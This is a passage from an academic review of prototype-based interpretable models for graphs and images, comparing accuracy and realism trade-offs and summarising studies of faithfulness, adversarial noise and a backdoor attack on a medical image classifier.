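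Here $\mathcal L_c$ rewards similarity to prototypes of the correct class, $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding the training graphs, and $\mathcal L_R$ is the squared distance between the prototypes' node vectors and their starting values. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two constraints.

The decoder computes an edge's strength from the features of its two nodes. It keeps an edge from the starting graph if its strength is above 0.2, but adds a new edge only if its strength is above 0.8. Suppose the six carbons of a ring all decode to the same features. Every pair of carbons then gets the same strength, say 0.5, so the decoder keeps the six bonds of the original ring and rejects the other nine possible bonds. The prototype's ring then comes from the real molecule it started from rather than from training.

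The result can still be chemically impossible, because edges that pass the threshold keep their fractional strengths and the features need not describe a single kind of atom. Dai and Wang note that designers could add chemical or other domain rules at this step.

PxGNN was between 0.4 and 1.2 points more accurate than a graph convolutional network on four datasets. Dai and Wang also retrained PxGNN with parts of the method removed and tested these versions on a citation network and a set of sentences represented as graphs. Removing either the reconstruction term or the pull towards the starting graphs lowered accuracy. Freezing the prototypes at the real starting graphs also lowered it, by a large margin according to Dai and Wang. On a second citation network, accuracy was highest with moderate constraints and fell when the reconstruction weight was too large.

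The best prototypes in these experiments could move away from the real graphs, but only a short distance. This result may apply only to models with a decoder. According to Dai and Wang, the decoder produces sensible graphs only from vectors like those it was trained on, so unconstrained prototypes decode badly. The template network has no decoder, so a similar constraint need not improve its accuracy.

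Dai and Wang also measured the quality of the prototypes, which few other papers do. They tested how confidently a separately trained network assigned each prototype to its class. On MUTAG, this confidence was 94.5 percent for PxGNN and 55.9 percent for ProtGNN. But a classifier can assign high confidence to an impossible molecule, as the invalid graphs from XGNN and GNNInterpreter showed. Another measure, the silhouette score, rates how well the prototypes divide the data into tight, separate groups, and it can also be high when a prototype is unrealistic.

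The measure closest to realism is the distance between a learned prototype and the known correct pattern. In one synthetic dataset, where that pattern was a small house-shaped graph, PxGNN's prototypes were 0.105 from it in the latent space of a separate network, compared with 0.364 for the better of two post-hoc explanation methods. On a second synthetic dataset, the distances were 2.231 and 2.884. Real datasets rarely come with a known correct pattern, so this test is hard to repeat on molecules. Dai and Wang also tuned PxGNN's settings partly for prototype quality, which favours it in all these comparisons.

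### Generating prototype images

ProtoVAE uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder maps each image to a narrow Gaussian distribution in latent space and whose decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of that distribution. A loss term pulls each distribution towards the prototypes of its class, most strongly towards those it already resembles, so the decoder learns to produce images from the region around the prototypes. Another term keeps the prototypes of a class different from each other.

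ProtoVAE's accuracy was within a point of the ordinary network's on all five datasets in the earlier table. Its constraints may still reduce accuracy, because ProtoVAE also has a decoder, which the ordinary network lacked. Learning to rebuild images can itself improve a classifier, and that gain may have offset a loss from the constraints.

One drawback is that the decoded prototypes are blurred, most of all for the varied photographs of CIFAR-10. Gautam and colleagues interpret the blur as showing that each prototype represents the average of a group of images, and they found that using more prototypes reduced it. An average of dog photographs can look unlike any real photograph of a dog, just as an average of two molecules can contain half-bonds.

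To support their interpretation, they show prototypes next to the three nearest training images. For example, one prototype of a 4 with an extended bar is closest to real 4s with the same feature. They do not report how far the prototypes are from the data. Their numerical tests measure how faithfully heat maps mark the pixels responsible for a similarity score, not how realistic the prototypes are.

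A decoder gives only an approximate picture of a prototype. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) avoids the approximation with a normalizing flow, a network that can run exactly in reverse. In its model, ProtoFlow, each prototype is a Gaussian distribution in latent space. Running the network backwards on samples from that distribution produces a range of images. These can help a user work out whether a blue jay prototype represents the bird's colour, shape or feathers, which a single image cannot show. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of existing prototype networks.

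Exact inversion makes a prototype visible but does not make it realistic. Carmichael and colleagues note that the prototypes of an earlier invertible model looked like noise, so its designer displayed the nearest training images instead. Templates on raw graphs need no decoder, yet they also look unlike molecules. ProtoFlow's loss keeps prototypes close to the data by rewarding distributions that make altered copies of the training images probable.

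### Restricting the comparison to part of the graph

A real piece of a molecule can be a poor prototype if it has nothing to do with the label. Seo, Kim and Park criticize ProtGNN on these grounds in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*. ProtGNN compares its prototypes with the embedding of a whole molecule, so common but uninformative parts can dominate the comparison. Their own model, PGIB, first selects the part of the graph that matters for the label.

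A graph network computes a vector $h_i$ for each node, and a small additional network gives the node a probability $p_i$ of being kept. The model then replaces the vector with

$$z_i=b_i h_i+(1-b_i)\,\epsilon$$

where $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as the node vectors. A loss term penalises information that gets past the noise, while the classification loss rewards keeping what predicts the label. The model pools the resulting vectors and compares them with seven prototypes per class. It also merges the most similar prototypes and projects them with a tree search like ProtGNN's. In PGIB, projection keeps the prototypes realistic, and the noise is meant to keep them relevant.

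The table gives accuracy in percent. GIN is the ordinary graph network that all the models in the comparison use as their encoder.

| Dataset | GIN | ProtGNN | PGIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 80.5 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| PROTEINS | 70.3 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| NCI1 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| DD | 72.0 | 69.2 | 73.4 |

Seo and colleagues also varied the penalty on information. Accuracy on PROTEINS fell significantly when the penalty was large, because useful parts of the graph disappeared. It also fell without a penalty. A moderate constraint worked best, as in Dai and Wang's experiments.

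PGIB's gains are hard to attribute to its prototypes, though. Its final layer receives the pooled vector of the selected part as well as the similarities to the prototypes, so the prediction can bypass the prototypes. An explanation that lists only the similarities leaves out part of the computation. Other design choices also have large effects. Summing the node vectors instead of taking their maximum lowered PGIB's accuracy on PROTEINS from 77.1 to 60.9 percent, a larger difference than any in the table.

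The restriction is also looser than it looks, because PGIB adds noise only after message passing, when each node's vector already reflects its neighbours. A retained carbon atom's vector can therefore contain information about a nitro group that the explanation marks as removed.

Seo and colleagues tested the selected parts on four molecular properties. When the model received only the half of each molecule's nodes that it had rated most important, its accuracy fell by 38 to 54 percentage points. With only the other half, it fell by 64 to 80 points. PGIB did better overall than the four explanation methods in the comparison, but the selected half was far from enough to reproduce the model's predictions.

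### Judging realism from drawings

Researchers most often use drawings as evidence that prototypes are good, but they disagree on what a good prototype looks like. Zhang and colleagues count both carbon rings and nitro groups as signs of mutagenicity, so they see a MUTAG prototype with a ring as a success. Dai and Wang treat a carbon ring with a nitro group as the correct pattern. Seo and colleagues consider the rings irrelevant and criticise ProtGNN for including them. The same drawing could count for or against a method, depending on which view is used. Even a nitro group is weak evidence, because nitro groups occur in MUTAG molecules of both classes.

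None of these papers compares the distance between each prototype and its nearest real example with the typical distance between real examples, which would be the most direct measure of realism. For projected prototypes, the distance to the nearest real example is zero by design immediately after projection. For PxGNN and ProtoVAE, making the comparison would require only the trained model and its data.

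### Is there a general trade-off?

The table collects the changes in accuracy that each comparison found, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the constrained model was more accurate.

| Method | Compared with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | all training examples as prototypes | +0.6 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | ordinary network, same encoder | −28.0 to −3.7 |
| ProtGNN | ordinary network, same encoder | −4.8 to +9.0 |
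| PxGNN | graph convolutional network | +0.4 to +1.2 |
| ProtoVAE | ordinary network, same encoder | −0.1 to +0.8 |
| PGIB | GIN | +1.3 to +6.8 |

Developers of a competing model retrained the model that shows the large losses in the table, while all the other figures come from each method's own developers. ProtGNN's results show the same pattern. It usually beat ordinary networks in its own developers' evaluation, but in Dai and Wang's it was 0.7 to 5.6 points less accurate than a graph convolutional network on all four datasets.

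Differences between evaluations are often larger than the effect of keeping prototypes close to the data. GIN's accuracy on MUTAG was 93.3 percent in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 87.1 percent in Dai and Wang's, and 80.5 percent in Seo and colleagues'. Comparing results across papers would therefore not reveal a loss in accuracy of two or three points.

In theory, constraining prototypes to be realistic can never improve the best achievable training loss, because an unconstrained model could use the same prototypes. The constraint may still improve accuracy on test examples if it prevents the model from fitting chance patterns in the training set, but it lowers accuracy if it rules out useful prototypes.

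Experiments that change only the constraint give mixed results too. On the Tecator spectra, accuracy fell as Hammer and colleagues gave more weight to representativity. Adversarial training lowered the average accuracy of learned shapelets by 4 points but raised accuracy on some datasets. PxGNN performed worse with weak constraints or completely frozen prototypes than with moderate constraints. These results suggest that forcing every prototype to be a real example or a class average is more likely to reduce accuracy than keeping it near the data, but they do not support a general rule that realistic prototypes reduce accuracy.

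The image models of 2026 use different approaches. ProtoSSL projects its prototypes, while ProtoGMVAE fits them to the data distribution.

Designers can often avoid losing accuracy by using more prototypes, but this requires more computation and makes explanations harder to read. Bien and Tibshirani's most accurate prototype set contained nearly half of the training images. On PROTEINS, the nearest-neighbour classifier computes about 1,000 distances for every new graph, while a template network with 4 to 16 templates computes 60 to 250 times fewer. A user can look at 16 templates but not at 1,000 proteins, although explaining a single nearest-neighbour prediction requires showing only the few graphs that determined it.

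## Why realistic prototypes can still mislead

Projection makes every prototype a real example or part of one. A prototype explanation also implies that people would recognise the similarity between the input and the prototype and that the prediction depends on it, but projection does not guarantee either.

Two hydrocarbons show how different molecules can receive a high similarity score. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbons and eleven carbon-carbon bonds. In both, two adjacent carbons have three carbon neighbours each and the other eight have two. Four of those eight are next to a three-neighbour carbon, and four are not. The neighbourhoods match at every round of message passing, so a graph network gives the two molecules identical embeddings. If decalin were a prototype in ProtGNN,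 bicyclopentyl would get the score of a perfect match. The prototype is a real molecule and the score does affect the prediction, but a chemist who reads "resembles decalin" would wrongly expect bicyclopentyl to have six-membered rings.

The template network would distinguish these two, because the FGW distance also compares the bonds directly. Models that compare only embeddings lack this safeguard. Most of the evidence about them comes from images. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 concern images and only one concerns graphs.

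### Noise that moves the match

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if image patches that the model scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They tested both directions on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species.

Their first experiment looked for patches that the model matches and people would not. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then searched for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that maximises

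$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{k\in S'} s_k(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} s_k(x+\delta)$$

where $s_k$ is the prototype's similarity to location $k$, $S$ is the original location and $S'$ is a location where the match would be absurd. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. After 40 steps of gradient ascent, the model matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The predicted species stayed the same in the examples they show, so only the stated reason changed.

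To measure how often this works, they attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted the attack as a success if at least one match moved. It succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with one network and 93.0 percent with a larger one. Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for the first network and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for the larger one.

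An attacker needs full access to the model and a reason to craft the noise, and such noise fools ordinary image networks too. Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising", but their other experiment requires no attacker.

### Compression as a hidden clue

JPEG compression leaves faint artefacts in a picture. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to 20 percent quality, left those of the other 100 species uncompressed, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. A real dataset could end up like this if its images came from different sources. They tested the models on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the uncompressed originals. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last two columns are for models whose training images each had a 50 percent chance of compression, whatever the species.

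| Network | Half the species compressed in training: same pattern in test | Same models, uncompressed test | Random compression in training: half compressed in test | Same models, uncompressed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The photographs of the untouched species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the compressed species. If both halves of the species have about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed half fell by 63 to 72 percentage points when the artefacts were removed. With the artefacts, the models were 2.6 to 4.7 points more accurate than ordinary ProtoPNets, because the artefacts made the task easier by showing which half of the species a bird is in.

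The prototypes were all patches of real bird photographs, and nothing in the explanations revealed the artefacts. For a compressed photograph, the model displayed a bird part next to a similar-looking part from the training data. For the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to a person, the similarity to that prototype dropped sharply, and the best-matching prototypes were often different.

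Randomly compressing the training photographs mostly solves this. The similarities became much less erratic, though not completely stable, and accuracy on uncompressed photographs stayed within two percentage points of an ordinary ProtoPNet's. The remedy is easy to apply, but it helps only with a clue that the developer already suspects the model is using.

### Attempts to fix the similarity

Later models build the same idea into the design. PIP-Net, an image model by Nauta and colleagues, is first trained to give the same latent features to corresponding patches in two altered copies of each picture. This should bring its measure of similarity closer to human judgement, at least for the kinds of alteration used in training. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so an explanation can show whether colour was responsible for a match. Elhadri and colleagues credit both models with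 progress, but note that PIP-Net still leaves the meaning of its prototypes unspecified and that LucidPPN leaves shape and texture unexplained.

They also discuss two ways to describe a match in words. A vision-language model can describe what two patches have in common, but its description may have nothing to do with why the classifier matched them. The other way is to change one property of the input, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still matches, which tests the classifier itself. The same test works on molecules, where one can replace an atom or open a ring and see whether the score changes.

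### Birds classified with car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show that a prototype's picture can be only loosely related to its role. They started with ProtoViT, a recent prototype model for images, trained on the same bird photographs. They replaced each of its stored vectors with the most similar vector from a collection of car photographs, then retrained the final layer. In a milder variant, they took the replacement vectors from photographs of 13 bird species not in the dataset. The table gives percent accuracy on the original bird task.

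| Network | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best network lost only 1.5 points when every prototype came from a car. Blue birds matched blue car parts, and DeiT-Small recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

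The manipulation works partly because it picks the nearest car patch in latent space, so the stored vector may move only slightly even though its picture changes completely. The retrained final layer can then compensate for much of the remaining error. A template network's readout can do the same when it classifies graphs by their distances to templates from other classes. When Baniecki and Biecek instead projected onto car photographs during training, without this matching step, accuracy was 9 to 16 points below the original.

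No honest developer would project bird prototypes onto cars, so the experiment shows what the architecture permits, not what normally happens. It matters for normal models because a reader could not tell if the same thing happened there. When a bird's eye appears next to another bird's eye, people assume that the model matched eyes, but it may have matched a dark, round, shiny spot, as it evidently did with the headlight. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. Realistic prototypes make it worse, because an odd-looking prototype prompts the reader to ask what the model is matching.

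### What people make of real prototypes

Few researchers have tested prototype explanations on people. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people the prototypes that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had learned for ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and shares them among classes.

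| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy in guessing the class from its prototypes | 98% | 55% |
| Prototypes rated fully useful for identifying the class | 27% | 20% |

People could nearly always name the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes, yet they rated only about a quarter of those prototypes fully useful. A few recognisable patches are enough to guess the class when there are only ten very different classes to choose from. The guessing task measures whether prototypes depict their class, which is close to representativity, but not whether people understand why the model matched a particular input. ProtoTree scored low partly because of its design, in which many prototypes on the path to a class come from other classes.

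The same researchers also cropped a photograph of a western grebe to the head, and two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes belonged to other species. Cropping or rotation did not change ProtoTree's path. They then built a simple artificial dataset in which each class had two solid shapes found in no other class. ProtoPNet learned two prototypes per class, but both showed the same shape. One shape is enough to identify the class, so the loss does not require the model to learn the other. In a harder version with shapes shared between classes, all the prototypes of one class showed background, yet test accuracy was still high.

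Elhadri and colleagues cite HIVE, a larger 2022 evaluation by Kim, Meister and colleagues, which found that prototype models' similarity scores clearly differ from people's judgments. In one example, ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to people. The survey adds that tests with domain experts on real tasks are widely considered the best way to assess explanations, but that researchers seldom run them because they are expensive. For molecular fragments, such an expert would be a chemist, and none of these studies involved one.

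### A sound match in the wrong place

The picture of a match can be wrong even when the model's similarity score is reasonable. ProtoPNet computes similarities on a coarse grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. But each grid cell contains information from a much larger area than the box. A match that depends on a bird's beak can therefore appear as a box around its neck.

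Prototypical relevance propagation, a method by Gautam and colleagues, instead traces the score back through the network to individual pixels. For one prototype of the red-breasted merganser, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that this method highlighted the beak, while ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the head, although both were meant to explain the same score. The pixel-level picture did not settle what the prototype meant, and the researchers concluded that the method did not clearly improve interpretability.

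Failures of display and failures of similarity call for different tests:

- Change the image outside the box. If the score changes a lot, the box leaves out something that the model uses.
- Change the image inside the box in a way that people would consider irrelevant. If the score changes a lot, the similarity itself differs from human judgement.

Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark for spatial misalignment that, like the first test, alters the background and measures how the prototype scores change. As a remedy, they propose a loss term that keeps a prototype's activation similar when everything except the displayed part is hidden. Another approach, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values to divide the score among the pixels.

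Such methods can correct where a match appears but cannot show what the model matched there. In the compression experiment, the artefacts covered the bird as well as the background, so even a perfectly placed box would have shown an ordinary-looking wing. A box is also ambiguous when it contains several things. Elhadri and colleagues give the example of a house-price model whose prototypes are large patches of neighbourhoods, which don't show which feature affects the price.

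### Whether graph networks use the parts they display

For graphs, the corresponding display highlights the subgraph that matched the prototype, such as a group of atoms. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested whether predictions depend on the highlighted part. They checked whether the label changed when they kept only that part, and when they deleted it. If the explanation is faithful, the label should rarely change in the first case and often in the second. As a baseline, they repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size.

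The table gives percentages, averaged over five runs, for ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, which compares prototypes with individual node vectors. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain. Ba2Motif is an artificial dataset in which the label depends only on whether a graph contains a small house shape or a five-node ring.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Label changes, only displayed part kept | Same, random part | Label changes, displayed part deleted | Same, random part |
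|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 82 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 20 |
| ProtGNN, BBBP | 85 | 14 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| PIGNN+P, MUTAG | 82 | 26 | 59 | 42 | 52 |
| PIGNN+P, Ba2Motif | 100 | 59 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| PIGNN+T, Ba2Motif | 98 | 21 | 57 | 58 | 56 |

ProtGNN's highlighted parts were somewhat better than random on MUTAG, scoring 10 percent against 18 percent for random parts. Without that baseline, the 10 percent would look like strong evidence of faithfulness. On BBBP, deleting the highlighted parts mattered no more than deleting random atoms. The worst case was PIGNN+P on Ba2Motif. It classified every test graph correctly, but deleting the part it displayed changed only 1 percent of its predictions, while deleting a random part changed half.

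In defence of these models, Christiansen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in terms of prototypes is faithful by construction, because the final layer uses only the prototype scores. The error enters when the software translates a prototype's score into particular nodes and edges, because that translation is inexact. If so, the failure is in how the explanation is displayed, but a chemist can still be misled, because they see the atoms and not the scores.

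### Why the displayed part and the prediction come apart

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, examined networks that first select a subgraph and then classify it, and which need not contain prototypes. The researchers measured faithfulness as the harmonic mean of how little the prediction changes when the rest of the graph changes and how much it changes when the selected subgraph changes. On a scale of 0 to 100, three such networks scored between 23 and 64 across four datasets.

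One cause is leakage, which occurs when discarded nodes still affect the result. As in PGIB, node vectors computed before the selection already contain information about the discarded neighbours. Discarded nodes can also have low but nonzero importance scores, which let them influence the result. Setting those scores to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of one network, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on BBBP, with no loss of accuracy. The same change lowered the accuracy of another network, GSAT, from 92 to 53 percent on an artificial dataset.

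How faithful an explanation appears also depends on the measure. A common measure of whether the selected part is necessary gave 18 when an explanation contained the top 30 percent of edges and 21 when it contained the top 90 percent, so it did not penalise padding. The measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose fell from 54 to 34. They also prove that for a broad class of ordinary graph networks, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the entire graph, so any shorter explanation is an approximation.

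Better engineering could remove leakage, but *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur without leakage. Suppose every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. The selecting part of the network can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the violet node for label 1 or only the green node for label 0. The classifier can then predict the label perfectly from the colour of the node it receives, but the explanation is a node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the label.

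They prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way. They also deliberately trained networks to do this. On MUTAG, three networks learned to display prescribed irrelevant atoms, and their accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of normally trained versions.

To detect such explanations, they propose the extension sufficiency test. It starts from the displayed part $R$ of a graph $G$, adds back pieces of the rest, and records the largest change in the network's output $f$:

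$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

In the example, the network displays the violet node for a graph with six blue and five red nodes. Adding back three red nodes and the green node, but no blue ones, flips the label to 0, so the violet node was not a sufficient reason for label 1. Tests that only delete edges miss this because the network's rule ignores edges.

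The last table gives the test's results for normally trained networks, with at most 50 altered graphs per explanation. MNISTsp consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the network displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, MUTAG | 80.6% | 64.5% | single atoms that reveal little about the class |
| SMGNN, MUTAG | 77.9% | 75.2% | single atoms that reveal little about the class |
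| GSAT, MNISTsp | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| SMGNN, MNISTsp | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |

The failure is common but not inevitable, and it depends on both the network and the data. The test may wrongly reject some explanations, because an altered graph can be so unlike the training data that the prediction changes for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk to miss fewer bad explanations. A network can also pass the test by presenting the whole graph as its explanation, as GSAT did on a dataset of sentences.

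None of the networks in this study uses prototypes. PGIB might learn a similar code, since it also selects part of the graph before comparing it with prototypes. No one seems to have applied the test to it. The template network cannot fail in this way because it has no selection step.

Another check is to run a network again on its own explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing networks often give a different explanation the second time, but that the changes mostly affect unimportant edges, which is mildly reassuring about the important ones. This check would not expose the colour code, though, because a network given just the violet node can only return that node again.

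### Prototypes as a way to find errors

Defenders of prototype models can answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that a flawed explanation can still expose a flawed model. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that these models give insight into their full decision process, while most other explanations only approximate it. Baniecki and Biecek reject the idea that this makes prototype models safer than ordinary networks, but agree that prototypes are useful for questioning a model's reasoning.

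PIP-Net, trained to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions, learned a prototype that showed coloured patches. In the dataset, such patches appeared only in pictures of benign lesions, so the model had learned a shortcut that anyone can see in the prototype. For graphs, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) traces a mistake by PIGNN to a prototype that had detected a grid pattern in part of the input.

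Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPDebug, which lets users flag the bad prototypes they find and adds a loss term that stops the model from learning them again. But this feedback can lower accuracy if the model's useful features don't match human intuition, and a malicious user could corrupt the model.

Distances to prototypes can also help detect unfamiliar inputs, without anyone having to interpret a picture. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype to detect images of anything else. The AUC was 95.8 percent for photographs of house numbers but only 69.1 percent for the remaining 50 bird species. PIP-Net's built-in check worked less well in Baniecki and Biecek's tests, where models trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs as familiar.

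Their second attack shows that inspection can miss a model's errors. They retrained PIP-Net so that a small trigger patch in the corner of a medical image would flip its prediction, while an extra loss term kept the latent features close to those of the unmarked image. With the strongest of three networks, the trigger flipped 91.0 percent of skin lesion predictions, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 percent. When the attack succeeded, the explanation showed plausible patches of skin and did not highlight the trigger. Inspecting the prototypes would not reveal the attack either, because PIP-Net illustrates them with training images, none of which contains the trigger.

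People could spot the skin lesion shortcut because the coloured patches were visible in the training images. The compression artefacts were also in the training images, but people could not see them, and the trigger was not in the displayed images at all. Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for security-critical uses, since these predict named, labelled concepts before the class and have no prototype pictures to swap. They note that no one had yet tried to hide a backdoor in one.
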